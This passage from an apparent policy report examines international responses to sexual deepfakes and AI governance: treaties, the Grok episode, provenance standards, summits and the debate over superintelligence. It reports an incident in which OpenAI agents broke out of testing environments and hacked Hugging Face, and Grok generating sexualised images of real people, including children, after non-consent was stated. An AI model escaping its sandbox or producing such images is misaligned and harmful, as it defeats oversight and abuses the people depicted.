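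| A search result for a site that had been taken down, for example by prosecutors | 26 |

The claim that one in six women is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography is easy to misread. Eight members, all women, had a live manipulated image on these sites, which is about one in 35 of the women. Some of the 37 dead results may never have had an image behind them, because sites misuse well-known names to attract searches.

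Search results from seized sites are still a problem. Authorities seized the site CFAKE in June 2026, yet almost four months later Google still returned results from it for 10 members. It also returned results for 10 members from other sites that New York prosecutors had seized more recently. Someone who searches for a politician can learn from these results that fakes of her exist, and perhaps look for copies elsewhere. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result from a site once the authorities have seized it. The EU could require Google to do this without other countries' agreement.

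The method could miss abuse as well as overstate it. The researchers used Google, so they could not see private chats, pages Google had not indexed or pictures posted without the victim's name. They also chose not to download any images, and some of the 200 sites specialise in real photographs, so some results may not involve AI. Members of parliament are also better known than most victims, which probably makes strangers more likely to target them. A single search over five days could not show whether EU law had reduced the abuse.

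The audit does explain why the law has so little effect on these sites. Most are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU. The strongest duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. European data protection law already forbids sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, but regulators often can't find out who runs a site. So premise 2, that states acting alone can't deal with some of the harm, is true of many of these sites.

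It is less true of the companies that keep the websites running. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its support. As in the example of the ten countries, a government may be able to put pressure on a foreign site through banks, search engines and hosting companies. Shultz and colleagues propose legal duties for all three.

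### Grok in early 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. They could reply to a stranger's picture, ask for a bikini or less, and Grok would post the result in public. The people in the pictures included politicians, celebrities and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which seemed to show children. The 23,000 figure is an estimate, and some of the images may not have met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls them "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

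X at first blamed its users, announcing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Jaruszewski (2026) reported on 7 January in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still making sexualised images of women and minors. Governments then put pressure on the company in several ways at once.

| January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
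|---|---|---|
| 2 | India | Gave X 72 hours to review Grok and report back |
| 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 | X | Limited Grok's image-making on the social network to paying users |
| 10–12 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation |
| 14 | California | Opened an investigation |
| 14 | X | Promised to stop Grok on X from putting real people in revealing clothing, and to block such images where they are illegal |
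| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act |

X thus changed its rules twice within a week, long before any regulator could finish an investigation. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and in December Vergnolle described the Commission's case as a "critical stress test" of the EU's law. Blocks work faster than fines. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted theirs within weeks, after X gave them assurances. But bad publicity was growing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of pressure contributed.

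The changes were also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok just after the 14 January announcement, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts, often after they had told it that the person had not consented.

Countries acting separately achieved a good deal against X without a treaty. But X was an unusually easy target because, unlike an anonymous nudification site, it has a famous owner, offices in many countries and advertisers to lose.

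X's second change also exposed a weakness in relying on national law. The company promised to block certain images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", so the protection depended on where the user was, not where the victim was. If Britain bans such images but another country doesn't, a user in the other country could still make an image of a British woman, and people in Britain could later see copies. She would benefit if more countries passed the same law, whether by treaty or by imitation.

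Action against a foreign company can also turn into a dispute between governments. In a separate case about transparency, the EU fined X €120 million at the end of 2025 and accepted the company's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The US government nevertheless announced it would join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Smaller countries may hesitate to fine an American company if they expect a similar reaction.

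### Do existing treaties cover deepfakes?

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the first global treaty that requires its members to criminalize sharing intimate images without consent, according to Biometric Update's *UN’s first cybercrime convention sparks concern over data requests*. In October 2025, 72 countries signed it in Hanoi. Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026) reports that 96 had signed by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States hasn't signed, although it called the articles on intimate images and child abuse "an historic achievement" (The Regulatory Review, *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Is a Promethean Moment*, 2025).

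Whether the treaty covers sexual deepfakes of adults depends on how Article 16 defines an intimate image. The definition, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires "a visual recording of a person" that was "private at the time of the recording". A deepfake made from a holiday photograph doesn't seem to qualify, because the photograph may have been public and the sexual scene never happened. SPIL Mumbai, an Indian law society's blog, therefore concludes that the article covers only genuine private recordings.

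The Dutch government disagrees. According to *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026), it told the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, that the convention already criminalises the relevant conduct and that the technology used to make deepfakes doesn't exclude them. The definition includes recordings "made by any means", which slightly supports the Dutch reading. But it is hard to see how an invented scene could have been private when someone recorded it, so the narrow reading is more likely to be right. Members can still punish deepfakes under their own laws, but Article 16 probably doesn't oblige them to.

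Other kinds of deepfake fit the treaty better. Article 14 covers sexual material that depicts anyone under 18, including in simulated activity. Members can leave out images that depict no existing person, but not deepfakes of real children. Article 13 covers online deception used to trick someone out of money, so it would apply to the Arup fraud. But the ban on supplying criminal tools covers only tools for offences such as hacking. A company that sold a nudification tool would break the treaty's rules only if prosecutors could show that it took part in a particular offence.

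The treaty also requires members to help each other gather electronic evidence, both for the crimes it lists and for any "serious crime", one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If sexual deepfakes of adults aren't on the list, this help would be available only where they count as a serious crime, and national penalties differ so much that only some countries could use it. The sentences in the table come from Bailie.

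| Offence involving a sexual deepfake of an adult | Maximum sentence | Serious enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing, Canada | 10 years | Yes |
| Making, South Korea | 7 years | Yes |
| Sharing, Ireland | 7 years | Yes |
| Sharing, Australia | 6 years | Yes |
| Publishing, United States (federal law) | 2 years | No |
| Sharing, Netherlands | 2 years | No |
| Making, England and Wales | Only magistrates' courts can try it | No |

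The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which about 80 countries have joined, has no offence of sharing adults' intimate images, but it requires members to help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime, whatever the maximum sentence. It may therefore be more useful to a Dutch or British victim than the newer UN convention, as long as the country hosting the site is a member. Russia and China, among others, are not.

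European governments aren't convinced they need another treaty. Peralta Gutiérrez reports a January 2026 survey of 16 of them, in which 12 wanted any new text on deepfakes to cover sexual images made or shared without consent, and two didn't. Only eight wanted it to cover deepfakes that mislead the public about politics or security. Support was strongest for covering sexual images, where the evidence of harm is also strongest. When asked what form a text should take, 11 chose a non-binding recommendation, four a protocol to an existing treaty and three a new convention, and some chose more than one. Germany and Britain opposed any new instrument. Norway added that non-binding guidance could come sooner and might make it easier to work with platforms.

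### One complaint against an offshore site

Suppose an Australian teacher finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a website whose server is in another country. Suppose also that the UN convention has taken effect and both countries have joined. Her case might go like this:

1. Australian police open an investigation. The convention lets a country claim jurisdiction over a crime against one of its nationals, even if the offender is abroad.
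2. Through a network of contact points that operate day and night, they ask the other country to help locate the server and the company that runs it.
3. They ask it to preserve the uploader's account data. It must usually do so for at least 60 days, even before it has decided whether to hand anything over.
4. Australia's central authority sends a written request that sets out the facts, the evidence it wants and the reason.
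5. The other country decides whether to help. It can refuse if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its security, sovereignty or other essential interests, but it must give reasons.
6. If it agrees, its authorities obtain the data under their own law. They might find an email address and a payment account that point to a third country, where the police have to start again.

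The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found in 2014 that such requests normally took between six months and two years. That may be fast enough to convict someone, but it is too slow to stop the picture from spreading. The request is also mainly for evidence, so the site could keep the picture up in the meantime. If the teacher lived in Rotterdam, the other country would probably have no duty to help, because of the two-year maximum sentence.

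Anthony Rotondo posted sexual deepfakes of well-known Australian women on MrDeepFakes. When Australia's online safety regulator ordered him to remove them, he replied from the Philippines that the order meant nothing to him because he didn't live in Australia. Police arrested him after he flew back to Australia in 2023, and in September 2025 a court fined him A$343,500. If he had stayed abroad, Australia would have needed another government's help.

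States could fix the largest gap in the UN convention by extending Article 16 to realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. Sexual deepfakes would then be on the treaty's list of crimes, so the duty to share evidence would apply whatever the maximum sentence. This supports premise 3, that international rules could reduce the harm with acceptable downsides. However, requests would still be slow, and offenders could look for a host country outside the treaty. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider a protocol to the convention, and the protocol could include this change.

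### Shared records of where an image came from

Technical standards allow cooperation without a treaty. The best known is Content Credentials, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations developed through a coalition called C2PA. A camera or AI program that supports it attaches a record of when and how it made a file. It also computes a hash of the file's contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and use the hash to detect any later change to the file.

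The main weakness is that a missing record proves nothing. Taking a screenshot usually removes the record, and many websites delete it when users upload a file. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice that it wasn't real. Governments could reduce this loss by requiring platforms to keep and display the records, and a common format would save companies from building a different system for each country. Dennis and colleagues likewise found that provenance benefits strongly from international work.

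People who make abusive images won't use software that identifies them, so provenance records are most useful for showing that real recordings are real. A journalist with a digitally signed video of a politician taking a bribe can answer the claim that AI made it. But the record can also endanger the journalist's source if it reveals who filmed the video and where, so people need to be able to leave out personal details.

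### Satire and mistaken removals

Laws against deepfakes can restrict legitimate speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged them. A law on political falsehood requires officials to decide what is false, what is satire and what might mislead a voter. This is much harder than deciding whether a person consented to a sexual image, which is mostly what laws on such images depend on.

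Satire is still a hard case. In July 2025 the American comedy *South Park* broadcast a deepfake of a naked Donald Trump walking through a desert. The EU ban applies to realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, and its core definition depends on consent and doesn't mention satire. Regulators will probably leave comedians alone, but it would be better to write an exemption into the law. The US offence already excludes depictions that are a matter of public concern, and Peralta Gutiérrez suggests that a European recommendation should exclude legitimate satire, art, journalism and research.

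The American removal rule is more open to abuse. A platform risks a penalty for leaving an illegal image up but not for deleting a lawful one by mistake, so it has a reason to delete images before checking whether they are illegal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would "use that bill for myself too". Penalties for dishonest requests and a quick way to appeal would reduce the danger without slowing removal in clear cases.

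### Cybercrime law in the hands of repressive states

Talks on a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention could also make the treaty worse. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. Russia wants to add offences covering extremism and some statements about history, plus a catch-all offence for other harmful acts online (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Governments could use any of these offences against critics abroad.

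Even the existing text carries some of this risk. Thailand punishes insults to its monarchy with up to 15 years in prison, so that offence passes the four-year test that British and American deepfake offences fail. If Thailand joined, it could ask other members for evidence about its critics. The convention lets a country refuse if it has substantial grounds for believing that a request was made to punish someone for their political opinions. But this protects people only if the government receiving the request wants to refuse, and two governments that jail their critics could help each other.

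Other governments have so far resisted the worst proposals. In 2024, Iran forced votes on removing human-rights safeguards and lost them all (Walker and Oliveira, 2024, *The final call*). Russia wanted a treaty on extremism and subversion but got one that mainly covers crimes such as hacking and fraud (Meduza, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*). On the new protocol, Britain has asked whether the convention falls short and, if so, whether other international agreements fill the gap. Norway, New Zealand and the EU have also called for restraint.

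A narrow addition on sexual deepfakes would probably pass Britain's test. Anjum and Abdalla are right that most of the convention is technology-neutral and can apply to crimes committed with AI, but the word "recording" makes Article 16 an exception. Advocates should still be willing to drop the addition if getting it means accepting a global crime of spreading false information. Without it, the women it would help could still use national law and the Budapest Convention, but a journalist abroad might have no protection against the new crime.

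### Models that no supplier controls

Banning companies from supplying a tool has little effect on people who already have it. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open image model, such as Stable Diffusion, and run it without any company monitoring its use. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned that making developers liable for every misuse of an open model would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. Under the EU's compromise, someone who deliberately modifies a model, for example by removing its safeguards, counts as the provider of a new system. That is fair to the original developer, but it helps only if regulators can identify who made the change.

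The AI Act also doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as a man who makes a fake of his neighbour at home. The EU's directive on violence against women, which member states must put into national law by June 2027, covers sharing such images but not merely making them. A law like South Korea's would cover the man as soon as he made the picture.

Even open models are distributed through websites that governments can influence. Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to imitate particular people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded these about 15 million times, mostly from the website Civitai. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Such pressure doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, but it makes abuse less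 convenient, which probably matters most for teenagers who would never set up a model themselves.

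## Do general international AI agreements cover these harms?

General AI agreements add almost nothing on weapons and only a little on deepfakes. Most of them leave out military AI, and on synthetic media they mainly call for labelling. So they don't fill two of the largest gaps in the specialised treaties and talks: AI targeting aids, which the CCW talks mostly leave out, and sexual deepfakes of adults, which the UN Cybercrime Convention probably doesn't cover.

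| Text or body | Legal force | Who has joined | Military use | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | 21 signatories by June 2026, and the EU has ratified | Excludes national defence | Requires measures on identifying AI-generated content |
| UN Global Digital Compact (2024) | None | Adopted by the UN General Assembly | Left to another part of the same package | Asks companies to label or watermark AI content |
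| UN scientific panel on AI (2025) | None: it reports evidence | 40 experts | Excluded | Not named in its mandate, though it reports on deepfakes |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | None: it is for discussion | Open to all UN members | Excluded | Not named in its mandate |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | None: voluntary commitments | At least nine governments and nine companies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

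### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe (2026) describes its convention as the first binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date of entry into force for the EU, so the treaty was apparently not yet in force by mid-2026. The Biden administration signed it for the United States in 2024, but ratification under President Trump is very unlikely.

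Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", because the Council's 1949 founding statute keeps defence outside the organisation's work. A state can also exempt activities that protect its national security. The convention would therefore apply to a police force that uses software to search for a suspect's face, but not to an army that uses similar software to choose targets.

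The convention is more relevant to deepfakes, but it requires little. Each state must have transparency measures, including ones for identifying AI-generated content, and must try to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. It must also provide remedies for human rights violations and consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. A government could fulfil these duties by banning nudification tools, as the EU has done, but it could also consider a ban and decide against one. For private companies, states may either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". The convention would therefore be more useful to a victim in a country with weak laws for lobbying parliament than for bringing a court case.

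### What the UN's texts leave out

Guterres has called the Global Digital Compact the first universal agreement on governing AI, according to UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact calls on technology companies to counter harm from AI-generated content through "labelling, watermarking and other techniques", and on states to address sexual violence that technology makes worse. Autonomous weapons appear only in the main Pact, in a section on peace and security that mostly urges states to continue existing talks.

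The Compact also led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed on their terms of reference, which limit both to the non-military domain. The Assembly launched the Dialogue the next month. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, delegates at the launch discussed social, economic and scientific effects and left weapons to the Security Council, which had debated AI the day before.

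The first full session, in Geneva in July 2026, was "not intended to forge a treaty", GDN Online reported. At the opening, Guterres told delegates that killer robots are "morally repugnant" and that international law must ban them, according to L'Orient Today, although the forum had no mandate to discuss them. Protecting children was also a major focus of his speech, according to Greater Belize Media's *UN Chief Sounds Alarm as AI Outpaces Global Safeguards*, and he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies. Such a pledge could cover sexual deepfakes of children, but companies that make nudification tools would be the least likely to sign it.

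The panel can do more about deepfakes than the Dialogue can, because it can gather evidence on any civilian harm. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) introduced the panel's co-chairs in July. They are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of human extinction from AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who has long campaigned against online falsehoods. But the panel can't do the same for AI targeting, and no equivalent body collects evidence on military uses of AI, where independent evidence is hardest to get.

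### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Counts of its supporters differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders (allAfrica, 2026), so others may have joined by then. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the meeting.

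The Call is about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI. Its signatories promise a common framework for testing them, focused especially on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also promise to share warnings about serious incidents. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

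The Call does not mention autonomous weapons or deepfakes. Its focus on frontier models would make it a poor fit for either, since drones and nudification sites can run on much smaller or older models. Two of the signatories, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, make tools for generating images and video, but the Call does not ask them to prevent sexual deepfakes. Its most relevant passage acknowledges the danger of people stripping safeguards from openly available models, which is one way to make such images. The Call also says the law should clarify who is responsible when AI causes "large-scale damages", including across borders, but a single victim's case would hardly qualify.

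AI targeting aids fit the Call better, since the Maven system uses Claude, a frontier model whose developer signed the Call. But the tests the Call emphasises would not show whether Claude helps an army choose its targets carefully. The Call also commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", but President Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system US forces depend on. Both can be followed only if a model on a military network is no longer within its developer's control, in which case the commitment would not apply where the model is most dangerous.

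### Separate bodies, but not entirely separate members

Three of the five texts and bodies explicitly exclude military AI. The Compact leaves it to another document, and the Paris Call neither excludes nor addresses it. As a result, diplomats and military lawyers mostly handle autonomous weapons in the CCW, while justice ministries and police mostly handle deepfakes under the cybercrime treaties.

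The members overlap more than this division suggests. Russia, China and the United States all belong to the CCW, and all three can take part in the Global Dialogue. In the General Assembly, the same 193 states discuss disarmament in the First Committee and development in the Second. In October 2026 the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons. In November the Second Committee voted on a Russian draft resolution about the UN's role in AI, which covered only non-military uses. A government could connect the two subjects, but it would have to coordinate different diplomats and often different ministries.

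The exclusions have a reasonable purpose. A treaty that restricted targeting software would have had a much harder time attracting signatures from countries that use it, and Israel and the United States have both signed the Council of Europe convention. Without the exclusion, European governments might have had no treaty on civilian AI either. The drawback is that a product can move between civilian and military use much more easily than a subject can move between civilian and military negotiations. For example, a model that helps an office worker summarise reports can also help an officer rank targets.

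### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The main series of AI summits began with catastrophic risk and then moved towards investment. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Although the organisers had left misinformation off the main agenda, the declaration mentioned disinformation and AI's ability to "generate deceptive content". The first of Guterres's three requests at the summit was for action on existing threats from the release of powerful models, according to Global Issues' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023).

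In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "inter-related goals". Sixteen companies also promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. The declaration gave economic benefits the same prominence as safety, but the most specific commitments were still about safety.

The change was much sharper in Paris in February 2025. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and the final statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities included "making innovation in AI thrive", reducing digital divides and shaping the future of work. A short passage on safety praised the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not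 AI safety. About 60 countries supported the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. France dealt with human control of AI-enabled weapons in a separate declaration, which only about two dozen countries joined.

In February 2026 India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, which was the first in the global South. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. Most of the declaration concerned access to AI, skills and economic growth, and security and trust came under one of its several headings. India's technology minister announced more than $250 billion in investment pledges. Guterres told the opening ceremony that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN India's *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026).

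By November 2026 Macron had returned to the worries of 2023. The Paris Call is mainly about safety and names loss of control among the risks, whereas the Paris statement of 2025 barely mentioned safety. The change came after a group of autonomous AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the incident. In September France chaired the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

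Present harms were never at the centre of the summits, so the summits do not show a steady retreat from them. Deceptive content came up in passing, both when the main subject was catastrophe and when it was investment. None of the main declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi commits governments to do anything specific about sexual deepfakes or autonomous weapons.

### A global framework within a year

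On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua, he wanted them to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, allAfrica reports. Countries would also get support to put these into practice.

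The UN chief cited both present and future dangers. He mentioned recent technological outages and cyberattacks, AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not always anticipate, and the movement of power from governments to a few companies. He also referred to developers' warnings of threats to humanity's existence, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He called the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable" and proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but the framework's listed contents don't include one. Deepfakes are not among the dangers in these accounts of his remarks, though he told the Security Council about AI-driven falsehoods the next day.

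Supporters of the framework wanted it to have consequences for companies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She would make this "a condition of the sale". Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to access markets. Either idea could work without every country agreeing to it. Barbados is a tiny market, but an AI company would find it hard to ignore a group that included the EU and Japan.

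The United States had rejected such plans before Guterres made his. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration thinks that many international efforts promote burdensome regulation and increasingly serve China's interests, and it would rather set standards by exporting American technology. China doesn't oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Beijing gives up little by taking this position as long as Washington refuses such oversight.

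The industry is also divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The Second Committee's vote on the Russian draft that same week showed how hard it will be to reach any broad agreement. The draft would only affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so only 43% of the states taking part supported it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Many of the states that voted no did not oppose UN work on AI. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the text pre-empted another UN process.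 But if governments can't agree on who should host the discussion, a framework with independent oversight within 12 months looks very unlikely. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

### One framework or several agreements?

A single framework would be easier for small countries to take part in, because a government with three diplomats available can't follow the CCW, the cybercrime talks and half a dozen AI forums. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never joined any discussion on AI. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured money for the poorest countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

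A single framework could also let countries trade concessions on one subject for benefits on another. A country with little interest in testing rules might accept them in return for computing power, and participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. But such trades would mostly attract countries that lack AI. The United States doesn't need other countries' chips, and Russia is unlikely to give up autonomous weapons for access to a regional data centre.

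A treaty that covers several subjects faces opposition from states that object to any one of them. Suppose that out of 100 states, 80 would accept a rule on sexual deepfakes, 70 a rule on testing advanced models and 60 a rule on autonomous weapons. If states' views on the three rules were unrelated, only about 34 would accept a treaty containing all three (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336). Even if the same governments tended to favour all three, at most 60 would accept it, so the deepfake rule would lose at least 20 supporters. Negotiators could win some of them back by trading concessions, but probably not the major military powers.

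Separate agreements can also go ahead when relations are bad. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026 while taking opposite positions on global governance. The risk of separate agreements is that some harms are covered by none of them, and AI targeting aids are the worst example so far. A general framework would close that gap only if it covered military AI, and judging by existing frameworks, governments would probably exclude military AI to get the framework adopted.

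A compromise is a framework treaty with optional protocols. States would first agree on definitions, a scientific body and ways of sharing information, then add protocols on particular harms for those willing to join. The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone, but the Montreal Protocol imposed the first cuts two years later. The approach has worked less well elsewhere. States agreed on a framework for climate change in 1992 and have argued about emissions ever since. The CCW also has this structure, but it has no protocol on autonomous weapons. The design helps when governments are willing to accept the specific rule, as they were for ozone once substitutes for the chemicals looked feasible.

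Separate agreements are therefore better for autonomous weapons and sexual deepfakes. The two subjects need different experts and evidence, and neither agreement should have to wait for the other. A general framework would be most useful for shared tasks, such as testing widely used models, reporting incidents and helping poorer countries assess what they buy. Guterres proposed something close to this in Barbados, and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes a modest starting point of safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight.

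Targeting aids need their own agreement, or to be covered by whatever the CCW's members write by 2028. The voluntary declarations on military AI already contain some suitable principles, such as clear lines of command, but support for the declarations has fallen. Opponents of stricter rules could also use a general framework to delay them by arguing that a broader process is already dealing with the problem.

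## Does concern about superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed it. In the following months, several critics replied that such warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. If the critics are right, anyone who wants rules on autonomous weapons or deepfakes has a reason to oppose talk of superintelligence rather than just leave it out of their argument.

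Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, gave a talk in Berlin that June. According to *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023), she suspected that warnings about superintelligence were an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance to threats that may never arrive. She also thought the warnings suited technology companies, because focusing on a distant danger doesn't interfere with their current business. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI, complained that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately.

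Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from the same month, made two further objections. The idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, made the claim most precisely. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (October 2023), she wrote that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She thought existing AI systems could already kill people, and pointed governments to the ban on autonomous weapons that campaigners had long proposed. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, writing in Scientific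 American, listed deepfake pornography among existing dangers. Experts had voiced the worry about diverted attention before 2023, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*.

These critics were making at least three different claims. Warnings about superintelligence might take the public's attention, lawmakers' time or funders' money away from present harms. Any of these could be true without the others, since a foundation can change its priorities without voters noticing. All three also depend on what would have happened without the warnings. Someone who reads an article about extinction might otherwise have read one about deepfakes, or nothing about AI at all.

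Few people on either side offered evidence at first. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction, looked for some in late 2023. He examined new policies, Google searches, the critics' followers on Twitter, grants to their organisations, and the parallel with environmental politics. He thought each kind of evidence was weak by itself, but that together they gave some reason to doubt that concern about superintelligence draws attention away from present harms.

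### Public attention

The best test of the public version is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. One group saw five headlines and opening passages about existential threats, another saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items about AI in the style of The New York Times, so that the items would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

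Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how big the impact would be. The warnings of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the warnings' effect on ratings of immediate risks, where a negative number would indicate distraction.

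| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

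A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would look true by luck. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear effect in the table is an increase in concern about immediate risks.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the threshold and is about a twentieth of the distance from 1 to 10. The third study was larger and did not find the drop again, so it may well have been chance. But half the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third study can't rule out an effect in Britain.

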